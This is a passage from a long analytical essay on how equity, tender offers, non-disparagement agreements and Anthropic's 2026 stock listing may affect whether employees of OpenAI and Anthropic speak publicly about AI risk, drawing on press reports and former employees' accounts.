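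Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter. He explained at the trial that he didn't want OpenAI "to be destroyed", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He did not cite money as a reason, but his explanation doesn't rule it out, because the destruction of OpenAI would also have destroyed the value of its shares. Employees therefore had reason to sign whether they wanted to protect the company or their payout.

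Musk's lawyers evidently thought a financial stake could influence what employees say. When they asked Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified for the company, about his shares, he confirmed that they were worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). But someone who has believed in a company for years will often own a lot of its stock, and would probably defend the company even without it. Musk's own expert on charities had earned at least $300,000 from the case.

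### Other reasons to sign

The prospect of receiving millions of dollars in December cannot explain all the signatures. OpenAI had about 400 employees in the spring of 2023 and about 770 in November, so at least 370 had joined in between. Even if all 45 or so people who didn't sign were new, around 325 of the 725 signatories had been there for well under a year. Most of them probably had no vested shares to sell, though they did have unvested equity whose value depended on the company's survival.

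A single signature also had little effect on the sale. Once 600 colleagues had signed, another signature made Altman's return hardly any more likely, but a refusal might be remembered. This free-rider problem again suggests that money mattered most to the letter's organisers, if they had large stakes, and to those who signed for their colleagues' sake. Someone with no shares might still have signed so that a friend could sell theirs and buy a first house.

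Distrust of the board would have been reason enough for many employees to sign the letter. In her testimony, McCauley grouped the board's concerns about Altman under resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. Toner told the same interviewer that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024), but she gave that account six months after the letter. In November 2023 the staff had a popular chief executive, a short and vague statement from the board, and a deadline, so a person with no financial stake could reasonably have sided with Altman.

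Some staff may also have signed out of fear. According to *Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner said that many people were scared to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against others. She had good reason to look for explanations other than sincere support for the man she had helped dismiss, so her view of the staff's motives deserves somewhat less weight, as do the views of those who signed.

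Loyalty, fear, distrust and money all gave staff reason to sign the letter that week. It would be better evidence about the influence of money if one of these had given them reason not to sign, for example if they had stood to gain financially from Altman's departure and signed anyway.

The letter also concerned a dismissal, so it is at best indirect evidence about silence on risk, since a person could sign it and still warn the public about the next model. Some accounts make the connection look closer than it was. HRKatha, for instance, attributes the dismissal to disagreements over the pace of developing and commercialising AI, which would mean that the letter opposed slowing down. McCauley's testimony doesn't support that explanation, although she said that the stakes for safety were about to rise and that she doubted the board could still oversee the company properly.

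The senior managers who had complained about Altman are a closer example of employees staying silent about risk. In an article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley wrote that these managers had privately told the board of grave concerns. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* also reports Toner's claim that they sent screenshots and documents, and that some of them later tried to minimise what they had said. If she is right, they were willing to speak in private but not in public. Equity could explain that pattern, since a private complaint does little to lower the value of shares, but so could fear of a chief executive who had just won his job back.

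### From $86 billion to $852 billion

Employees received an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to take part in the sale, HRKatha reports, and OpenAI later opened the offer to former employees. The sale closed in early 2024 at the original $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024), so the price did not fall as some staff had feared.

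Three much larger valuations followed.

| | December 2024 | October 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | SoftBank | A group of investors | OpenAI itself |
| Valuation | $157 billion | $500 billion | $852 billion |
| Total sold | About $1.5 billion | $6.6 billion | About $7 billion |
| Sellers | About 400 eligible | More than 600 | Not given |
| Limit per person | $10 million | $30 million | Not given |
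| Average received | About $3.75 million if all 400 sold | Close to $11 million | Not given |

For the first sale, Goldman reported that SoftBank was prepared to buy up to $1.6 billion. OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees at the time, and the 400 eligible people included former staff, so at least four-fifths of the workforce could not sell because they had joined too recently to meet the two-year rule.

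Because of the wait, many employees who had joined just before or after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 could sell for the first time in the October 2025 sale. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, named Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer as the planned buyers. Sellers received an average of nearly $11 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. About 75 of them sold the full $30 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Together they took about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and the others received a little over $8 million each on average.

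OpenAI had tripled the limit for this sale, from $10 million to $30 million. The Decoder attributes the change to a request from investors, while Moneywise reports that the company said the old limit frustrated its top researchers and engineers. Both explanations can be true, since investors wanted more shares and the people with the most shares wanted to sell them.

In August 2026 OpenAI bought employees' shares without outside investors for the first time. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* does not give the number of sellers, any limit on sales or the average sale. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June but was reportedly considering a delay. OpenAI had been planning the purchase since March, when it raised $122 billion, so employees knew or could guess for months that another payout might be coming.

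Mascarenhas, in *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares*, reports that SoftBank bought about another $240 million in shares from a small group of current and former employees in a smaller deal in the spring of 2025. That brought the total sold since 2021 to nearly $3 billion, and the two later sales raise it to more than $16 billion.

### Control without a gag clause

Staff of a private company can sell their shares only when the company lets them, so whoever sets the terms of a sale has power over them without having to forbid anything. Deciding who takes part in next year's sale requires no stated reason, whereas a gag clause has to specify what people may not do, and a journalist can publish it.

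OpenAI's arrangements in early 2024 combined both kinds of power. Its exit papers told departing staff that if they didn't sign, they would not be eligible for future tender offers, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Even those who signed had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI." That June, CNBC described three tiers of seller:

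- Current employees sold first, and in at least two offers they could sell up to $10 million.
- Former employees typically sold months later, and in the same offers their limit was $2 million.
- Former employees who had joined a competitor took no part in the official offer, and instead sold directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved.

OpenAI aimed to hold about one sale a year. A current employee with $10 million in vested shares could sell all of them in one sale, while a former employee with the same holding would have needed five sales, or about five years.

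OpenAI had ordinary reasons for some of this. It told staff that handling former employees separately avoided delays for everyone else. It also said that the law required it to give all sellers in an offer the same information. That information had included unannounced details of its deals with Microsoft, which OpenAI said it didn't want competitors' employees to see. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI was playing hardball but was far from the only company to do so.

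Former staff worried more about another clause, which allowed the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to buy back a former employee's units at fair market value. Each time employees received units, they had sent the American tax authority a form giving the units' fair market value as $0. A right to future profits can count as worthless for tax purposes on the day a company grants it, but some asked whether OpenAI could now take their holdings for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or required a repurchase at $0. It also said it had offered all eligible current and former employees the chance to sell at the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed.

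If that is accurate, the company never used its power against a critic. The power could still deter people from speaking, because they have to guess what the company will do. One former employee wrote to OpenAI in May 2024 asking whether it would exclude anyone from a tender offer under any circumstances. He said he needed answers before he and others could "feel safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity". He had not received a reply when CNBC published its report.

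A possible exclusion changes the earlier estimates of what Tomas stands to lose. Speaking was in his interest in only one case, in which he had already left, held $2 million in shares, and thought a delay would remove the whole risk of extinction. Suppose he now sees a 10% chance that public criticism will get him shut out of share sales, and that shares he can't sell for years are worth 30% less to him. His expected loss is:

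0.10 × 0.30 × $2 million = $60,000

His own added safety was worth only $10,000, so a selfish Tomas would keep quiet here too. The $60,000 loss is also fifteen times what he could expect to lose from a fall in the share price. For former employees of a private company, access to the next share sale can matter much more than the valuation.

### What changed in 2024

OpenAI made concessions in two steps. NBC Los Angeles reported that in May 2024, days after the press revealed the non-disparagement agreements, the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. In June it changed the rules for sales. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), current and former staff would have the same sales limit, former employees working at competitors would join the same offer as other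 former employees, and OpenAI would not enforce the buy-back clause.

Current employees still have priority when people want to sell more stock than investors want to buy. In the SoftBank sale, eligible holders had $2 billion of stock to sell and SoftBank wanted at most $1.6 billion. Suppose current employees held $1.3 billion of it and former employees $700 million, and everyone wanted to sell everything. Current employees would sell all their stock, while former employees would sell $300 million, or about 43% of theirs. An employee thinking of resigning over safety would have to consider that leaving could reduce how much stock they can sell.

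The new terms also did not cover donations. OpenAI had sometimes let current employees donate vested equity to charity, with tax advantages, and had told staff that it would probably not extend this to people who had left. It later opened these donation rounds to former employees, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*. For someone who has pledged most of their wealth to charity, being shut out of a donation round could be as strong a threat as being shut out of a sale.

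OpenAI still decides whether and when to hold a sale, how long people must have held their shares to take part, and how much each person can sell. When it is also the buyer, as in August 2026, it doesn't need an outside investor to agree.

Even before OpenAI changed its rules on share sales, three departing employees spoke out. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on long-term safety, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign the exit papers even though he expected to lose his equity. In early June, an employee who had just resigned told Altman in a company-wide Slack channel that his trust in the leadership was completely broken.

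### Does cashing out free people to speak?

Selling shares should weaken the financial motive for silence, at least in theory. An employee whose only wealth was $40 million in vested OpenAI shares could have sold the maximum of $30 million in October 2025. Before the sale, a 20% fall in the share price would have cost this person a fifth of their wealth. Afterwards, the same fall would have cost $2 million, or 5%, ignoring tax, and the employee would have had enough cash to live on without the job.

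But the remaining shares keep gaining value. OpenAI's valuation rose by 70% between the October 2025 and August 2026 sales, so the $10 million this employee kept would have grown to somewhat less than $17 million, allowing for the new shares OpenAI issued in between. New grants add more each year. The stake is still worth less than half of what it was before the sale, but the employee has also learned that it pays to hold shares. Anyone who sold in December 2024, when OpenAI was valued at $157 billion, saw the valuation triple within ten months.

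Anthropic employees sold less stock in the company's early 2026 share sale than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly been ready to buy. One possible reason is that some expected a better price after a listing, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site that cites The Information. Employees who choose not to sell can still lose money if bad news lowers the company's value, so a rule that lets them sell won't remove that risk.

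The limits also leave the largest stakes with the people whose warnings would count for most. The 75 or so who reached the $30 million limit probably included many of OpenAI's most senior staff, and at least some of them had more to sell. Employees who had worked there for under two years couldn't sell at all. The sale therefore did most for those in between, who had been there long enough to qualify and could sell most of their shares. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) quotes a description of tender offers as "just a release valve for liquidity", which seems about right, because they relieve the pressure on employees to find cash while most employees still own shares afterwards.

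Staff actions since then give only hints about whether cash from share sales makes people more willing to speak out. In April 2025, four months after the SoftBank sale, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them support Musk's case against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). By then OpenAI had also released people from the non-disparagement agreements and given former staff the same sales limit as current staff, so cash was one of several changes that could have made them bolder.

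In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a joint call for the United States to control the pace of AI development, according to a headline listed in 李's *IPO前再套现*. OpenAI finished buying employee shares about two weeks later, which suggests that a pending payout does not reliably keep people quiet. In October, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) described a dispute in OpenAI's internal Slack messages that the staff won. This came after the sale, but arguing with a president inside the company costs shareholders much less than warning the public.

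CTech mentions a wave of senior departures around the time of the August sale. The timing might suggest that people leave once they have cashed out, though that would not explain the most recent departure. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's AI ethics lead, had been there for less than a year, so she could not have sold any shares if the two-year rule still applied.

That rule would allow a better test than any of these cases. In October 2025, employees who had held their equity for 25 months could sell millions of dollars' worth, while colleagues at 23 months had to wait, and the two groups were probably alike in most other ways. If having cash makes people more willing to speak, the first group should have signed public warnings more often over the following year. The second group should have signed fewer until August 2026 and then caught up if the hope of a first payout keeps people quiet. A researcher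 with the names on the July statement could find most of the signers' hiring dates on public professional profiles.

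## Former employees who gave up shares or described the pressure

Hiring dates could show whether people with cash speak more often, but not why. Several former employees have explained their own reasons, and a few risked their equity by speaking.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement and expected to lose his vested equity as a result. The equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. The press estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million, so losing it would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000.

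Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he did not yet know what he would want to say and the thought of media attention scared him a bit. He believed he was definitely giving up most of what his family owned to keep that ability, whereas Tomas faced a 10% chance of losing $6 million.

On 17 May the news site Vox reported on the agreements, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman said the company would not take back anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo kept his, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese account of interviews that New York Magazine published in October 2026 with eight former employees of AI companies.

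From then on he had no job at OpenAI and had made no promise not to criticise it, but he held perhaps $2 million in its equity. Bad news that lowered OpenAI's valuation could cost his family a good part of its wealth. Even so, seventeen days after Altman's statement, he and others published an open letter warning that AI could lead to human extinction. His case is evidence against both financial motives for silence, the fear of forfeiting equity and the fear of a lower valuation.

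But very few people did what he did. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreements, and quotes Mowshowitz's remark that everyone had signed until Kokotajlo. Many of the signers presumably had no criticism to make, so we can't tell from the number how many concerns the agreements suppressed.

### William Saunders and the anonymous signers

William Saunders, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in February 2024, signed the agreement so he could still sell his equity. In June he gave an interview to TIME anyway, and said that by doing so he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars". OpenAI had already told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he evidently did not rely on that. He worried about being unable to sell his shares and did not mention their price.

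Saunders also signed the open letter, as did twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. They seem to have accepted the risk to the share price but avoided the risk to their jobs, as Tomas's calculations would suggest. However, the letter is a mild test because it asked companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation, which threatens a valuation much less than a demand to stop building new models.

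Speaking under their own names did not end the signers' careers in AI. Saunders now works at Anthropic, as does Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer who helped organise the letter. Neel Nanda, who signed while working at Google DeepMind, still leads a research team there. They did better than the Xerox whistleblower, whose lawyer thought no large company would ever hire him again. Tomas might therefore be able to replace his lost equity by joining a rival. But a company would probably rather hire someone who has criticised a competitor than someone who has accused the whole industry.

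### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and from May 2026 at Anthropic. He resigned in September with a post on X, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post.

Coxon said that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation at Anthropic. He was responding to people who suspect that AI companies' staff exaggerate the danger because a technology powerful enough to end the world sounds like a good investment. If they are right, equity gives staff a motive to talk about catastrophe rather than stay silent about it. Coxon insisted that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", and this was easier to believe because he had left without any Anthropic shares.

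How much he gave up is unclear. If his grant was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, with the first instalment after six months, then staying two more months would have brought him $500,000. He also still had equity in OpenAI. He had worked there since 2023, so he may have been able to sell some of it in the October 2025 sale, which would have made the Anthropic shares easier to give up.

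Coxon criticised OpenAI as harshly as Anthropic, even though he held OpenAI shares and might have gained from embarrassing Anthropic two months before its listing. He also said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, which would presumably have hurt the value of his remaining shares.

Before he left, he discussed his decision with many colleagues, most of whom agreed that the industry was taking serious risks. The Bhutanese quotes his description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can. In his post, he said he thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify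 pushing ahead. In the New York Magazine interview, he added that staying at a lab was a way of coping with powerlessness, since people could at least watch the next model being trained.

None of these reasons is financial. Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but tell him privately that they are afraid. This difference between what they say in public and in private fits deliberate self-interest better than the earlier reasons do. He suggests the motive is reputation, although an executive who wants to sound sensible may also be thinking of investors.

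Ian Krietzberg, a journalist quoted by Fortune (2026), objected that Coxon had revealed nothing new about either company's practices. Coxon left without Anthropic shares and still did not publish inside details, but he may have had none to publish. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was concerned about the future.

### The belief that the company must stay ahead

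Shaya Zarkesh, another former Anthropic employee, has explained in more detail how belief in a mission can distort judgement. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit in late summer 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the trouble starts from a sincere belief that the world would be better off if the people who build advanced AI understood its risks. Anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good then has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can more easily excuse whatever keeps it there.

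In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any research that makes models more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

The argument depends heavily on how bad the rivals are. As an invented example, suppose an employee puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if Anthropic leads and 20% if a rival does. Anthropic's work raises its chance of leading from zero to 50%, but it also speeds up the race, which adds three percentage points of risk whoever wins. The work then reduces the total risk by two points:

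0.5 × (20 − 10) − 3 = 2

If the employee decides that the rival is more careful than it seemed, and lowers its figure to 14%, the same work increases the risk by one point:

0.5 × (14 − 10) − 3 = −1

A better opinion of OpenAI is enough to make an Anthropic employee see their career as adding to risk rather than reducing it, even if they have learned nothing bad about Anthropic. Zarkesh thinks this gives Anthropic an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors, and that its staff have a personal incentive to do the same, because people who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh had begun to question the company's impact while still working there but "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left".

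Jeff Wu, who worked at OpenAI for six years and then at Anthropic before leaving it too, gave New York Magazine a similar description. He said OpenAI justified its work by the enormous benefits of AI, so it had to play down the most extreme risks somewhat, while Anthropic emphasised the risks but needed its competitors to be villains. Kokotajlo described a kind of moral debt, in which a company gathers power by building technology it admits is dangerous, promises to use that power for good later, and can always postpone doing so as long as its competitors keep going.

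### Telling the mission from the money

This is a serious alternative to the explanation based on shares, because someone on a flat salary could reason the same way. Coxon told New York Magazine that Anthropic's staff call themselves "ants" and readily move to duller, lower-status jobs when the company needs them to. That sounds more like devotion than greed, but such a move leaves an employee's existing shares untouched, so someone motivated by their shares might also agree to it.

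Most employees have both motives, and both make it attractive to believe that the company must stay ahead. But certain changes should affect the two motives differently.

| What changes | If shares sustain the belief | If the mission sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee sells all their shares | The belief weakens | The belief stays the same |
| A rival turns out to be more careful than expected | The belief stays much the same | The belief weakens |
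| All the leading companies could slow down together | The employee is still reluctant | The employee is in favour |

Zarkesh's case bears on the first two rows. Quitting ends a job and daily contact with colleagues, but employees normally keep their vested shares. Under the six-month wait that Coxon described, any equity Zarkesh received on joining would have begun to vest in spring 2025. If Zarkesh still held it while writing the letter, Zarkesh had a change of mind without losing the financial stake, which suggests that the colleagues mattered more than the shares. However, Zarkesh may have sold or donated the equity. Zarkesh also writes in the letter that the case for Anthropic became harder to believe as its competitors came to share many of its concerns, which is what the mission explanation predicts.

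On the third row, some staff of both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a call for the government to control the pace of development. This fits the mission as a motive better than money, but a slowdown across companies would also cost shareholders less than one at their company alone.

Zarkesh worries that Anthropic will struggle to support any rule that would make it lose its competitive position, and that it may not be able to tell its good arguments against a rule from its self-interested ones. But in the letter, Zarkesh also credits the company with recent sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Neither the share price nor the need to stay ahead can fully explain those decisions.

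### What other former staff have blamed

Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI and left in late 2024, blamed the race too. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports his public statement, in which he described a "really bad equilibrium" where even a responsible company has to speed up because others can cut corners. He did not mention his equity, but he said that when he thought about how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would make it that far. Someone who doubts that humanity will last that long has less reason to protect the value of shares they are keeping for retirement.

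Mrinank Sharma worked at Anthropic on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his February 2026 resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that the organisation constantly faced pressures "to set aside what matters most". He did not say what the pressures were, so they may not have been financial.

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's major releases, gave a simpler explanation. In an Atlantic article, summarised by 不懂经, he recalled that he and his colleagues rushed from one launch to the next and had very little time to consider fundamental changes. People this busy may not raise concerns because they haven't had time to form any.

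The eight people New York Magazine interviewed had left for various reasons, including military contracts and a wish to study job losses from outside. According to 不懂经, they had known about the dangers of AI before they joined, but later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. One researcher told Kokotajlo that he was nobody now that he had left, and asked who would protect him. Leaving would frighten people who feel that way even if they could keep all their shares.

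### Who speaks, and how well they know their reasons

These accounts come almost entirely from people who did not keep quiet for money, so they are bound to make money look unimportant. Suppose 100 worried employees leave a company. Sixty keep quiet to protect their shares, 30 keep quiet for other reasons, and ten speak. A journalist who interviews the ten will find nobody who kept quiet to protect their shares, although most of the group did.

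Coxon partly avoids this problem by reporting what colleagues who stayed told him. But someone explaining to a departing friend why they are staying would probably rather mention the race with China than a vesting date. In Movchan's survey, where AI workers did not have to explain themselves to a colleague who was giving up his shares, fear of losing equity was a common reason for keeping quiet in meetings. Coxon and the survey may both be right, since he was describing why people stay in their jobs, not why they keep quiet.

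People who answer honestly can still be wrong about their motives. The advisers in Moore's experiments, for example, badly underestimated how much their role had swayed them, even though they had acquired the bias within the hour. Zarkesh could easily be right to have noticed motivated reasoning but wrong about its cause, especially since it is more pleasant to find that you want to be good than that you want to be rich.

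Leaving also creates a bias, because someone who has given up a prestigious job wants to believe the decision was right and can now find plenty of people who agree. In the three months after quitting, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and the media. Zarkesh's new view may be more accurate than the old one, but both formed among people who shared them.

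Records from inside the companies would be more useful than anyone's memory. Coxon says that Anthropic's employees write essays to argue with one another about the company's direction. Only Anthropic could compare what the same people wrote before and after a large change in the value of their shares. That comparison could show whether their views had changed, without relying on them to know why.

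## Anthropic's stock market listing and its question to job candidates

Anthropic's staff went through a change of that kind on 19 November 2026, when the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Investors in the offering paid $83 a share, and Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds at about $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares, for just under $2 billion, and the rest of the proceeds went to the company. Most employees' holdings therefore had a public price, but little of that wealth had yet been turned into cash.

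### What the staff hold

Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, took the size of the staff's holdings from the company's filing. Employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other awards. At the offering price, these were worth:

1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) = $144 billion

1.1 billion × $83 = $91 billion

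The total is about $235 billion, close to the $232 billion that most newspapers reported. In *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, Fore (2026) divides the lower figure by 5,300 employees and gets roughly $44 million each.

Few employees have stakes close to the average. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that 600 early employees have more than $100 million each and that up to 2,800 have more than $10 million. If those estimates are right, the median employee has around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. But the estimates come from an outside model, not from Anthropic's records, and CNBC counted only "at least 400" people with more than $100 million.

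The total is also uncertain, because people who have already used their options own ordinary shares, which a count of options and awards leaves out. The selling rules allow a rough check of the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees, but not founders, could together sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. That came to about 315 million shares, so the group held around 3.15 billion, up to 250 million more than the options and awards. Some of these shares belong to people who have left, so dividing by the current workforce can't give an exact average.

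An option to buy at $2.91 behaves almost exactly like a share. If the price fell by 20% from $83, the option would lose 20.7% of its value. If the price fell to zero, the option holder would lose only $2.91 less than a shareholder. The studies of employees who own stock are therefore a better guide to Anthropic than the studies of options, except perhaps for recent hires whose options have a much higher purchase price.

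Press reports give different values for the company at that day's closing price of $97.17 a share. Cameron gives $1.27 trillion, while Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) gives nearly $1.8 trillion. According to MarketWatch, the prospectus listed about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, which makes the closing valuation $1.3 trillion. Free Press Journal's figure implies about 18 billion shares, so it presumably also includes those the company will issue for options, staff awards and convertible notes. Fore's valuation of $1.5 trillion at the offering price implies the same number of shares.

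The share price matters more to staff than either total. When it closed at $88.30 on 20 November, the value of their options and awards fell from about $277 billion to $251 billion. The average loss was nearly $5 million per employee in one day, though again most people lost far less.

### When they can sell

Before the listing, Anthropic worked on a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering and considered longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The final terms included a small sale by existing shareholders and a long lock-up that ended gradually.

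| Date | What becomes available for sale |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million shares held by staff and other insiders, excluding the founders |
| 15 December and 5 January | Up to 303 million shares on each date |
| 19 January and 2 February | Up to 353 million shares on each date |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Another 1.7 billion shares |
| The following months | Further batches after each earnings report, until no shares are locked up |

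The later batches include investors' shares as well as employees'. Fore reports that employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and that another 35% becomes eligible after the 2026 results. An employee with $10 million of stock at the offering price could sell $1 million on the first day and $3.5 million after the results, if all of it had vested. An employee who joined in the summer might have nothing to sell, given the six-month wait that Coxon described.

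This schedule gives Anthropic less power over individual employees than OpenAI has through its private share sales. Anthropic published the dates in a prospectus, and anyone whose shares are no longer restricted can sell them to the public without asking to join a private sale.

A listing also restricts when employees can sell their shares, because American law forbids them to trade on important information the company hasn't published. An employee who has seen an alarming test result may have to keep their shares until the result is public, and its publication could lower the share price. They can't lawfully sell first and speak afterwards, which would otherwise be the easiest way to escape the conflict of interest.

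### How would you feel if the stock went to zero?

Months before the listing, Anthropic was asking job candidates about the conflict between money and safety. In August, Mills reported that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee chosen for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them, which may explain the difference.

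Accounts also differ on when Anthropic began asking the question. Two former employees told Mills that it was not part of the process in their time, while posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said that Anthropic has held a culture interview since its first day. These accounts could all be true if Anthropic added the question to an existing interview around 2025, when its shares were rising quickly in value.

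The timing would also fit a worry attributed to her brother Dario, the chief executive. According to one of Mills's sources, he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. A company whose average employee is worth $44 million on paper will attract people who would never have applied to a small research group worried about catastrophe.

The question probably doesn't do much to keep them out. A candidate owns no Anthropic shares yet, so they can easily say that losing them would be fine. The answer Anthropic wants is also fairly obvious, and anyone has been able to read the question in the news since August.

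Suppose that 40 of every 100 candidates are committed to safety and 60 want the job mainly for the money. While the question is unfamiliar, 90% of the committed group and 40% of the others give an answer the interviewer likes. That means 36 committed candidates and 24 others pass, so committed people make up 60% of those who pass. Once everyone knows the question, perhaps 85% of those who want the money can give a good answer. The same 36 committed candidates pass, but so do 51 others, and the committed share falls to 41%, barely above the original 40%. These numbers are invented, but any question with a known right answer has this problem.

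Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, and that the company was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for some engineers. Much of this coaching consists of mock interviews with engineers, so it may be mostly technical, but a coach who has read the news would have good reason to mention the stock question.

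The question may count against honest candidates. One candidate wrote on Blind that they answered, "I would not be happy if the stock went to 0", and added that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer didn't seem to like this. But almost anyone would be unhappy to lose millions of dollars, including people who would support the decision that caused the loss. What employees would do matters more to the company than how they would feel, and a person who admits to mixed feelings may be more trustworthy than one who claims to have none.

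The question could still be useful in other ways. Some candidates may withdraw when they hear it, and those who join have at least heard that the company might one day put safety ahead of the value of their shares. If Anthropic's leaders ever do slow down, they can remind staff of their interview answers. This might make some staff less angry, because people like to be consistent.

Even an honest answer, however, would reveal little about whether an employee would stay silent about risk. Candidates are asked whether they would accept a decision that the leaders had already made for safety reasons. Silence is a problem when the leaders have decided to carry on and an employee thinks they are wrong. An employee who would willingly accept a decision that bankrupted the company could still never contradict its leaders.

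Anthropic's own conduct hasn't tested the staff's answers either. Mills mentions two decisions that could have cost the company money. It refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its models, and it limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. But after the dispute with the military, its Claude app reached first place in American app stores. Neither decision brought the valuation close to zero, so employees could approve of both without giving up much.

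### Does a pledge remove the motive?

At the offering price, each of Anthropic's seven founders had about $19.9 billion, according to Fore, so their pledges to give away 80% come to:

7 × 0.80 × $19.9 billion = $111 billion

Dario Amodei has presented giving money away as a response to the concentration of wealth, which he fears could "break society", and not as a way to protect his judgement. It would protect his judgement only partly, because each founder would still keep about $4 billion and would lose $800 million of it if the share price fell by 20%.

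Other employees can get their donations matched. Early employees can pledge up to half of their equity, and Anthropic adds three dollars for each dollar they give. Later employees can pledge up to a quarter, and the company matches their donations one for one. The table applies these terms to someone with $10 million in equity, assuming that the match rises and falls with the share price.

| | No pledge | Early employee pledges half | Later employee pledges a quarter |
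|---|---|---|---|
| Equity kept | $10 million | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Charities receive, with the match | $0 | $20 million | $5 million |
| Employee's loss if the price falls 20% | $2 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Charities' loss if the price falls 20% | $0 | $4 million | $1 million |

The pledge halves the early employee's personal loss, but the total loss to the employee and the charities rises from $2 million to $5 million. The pledge therefore gives an employee who cares as much about the charities as about themselves more reason to protect the share price.

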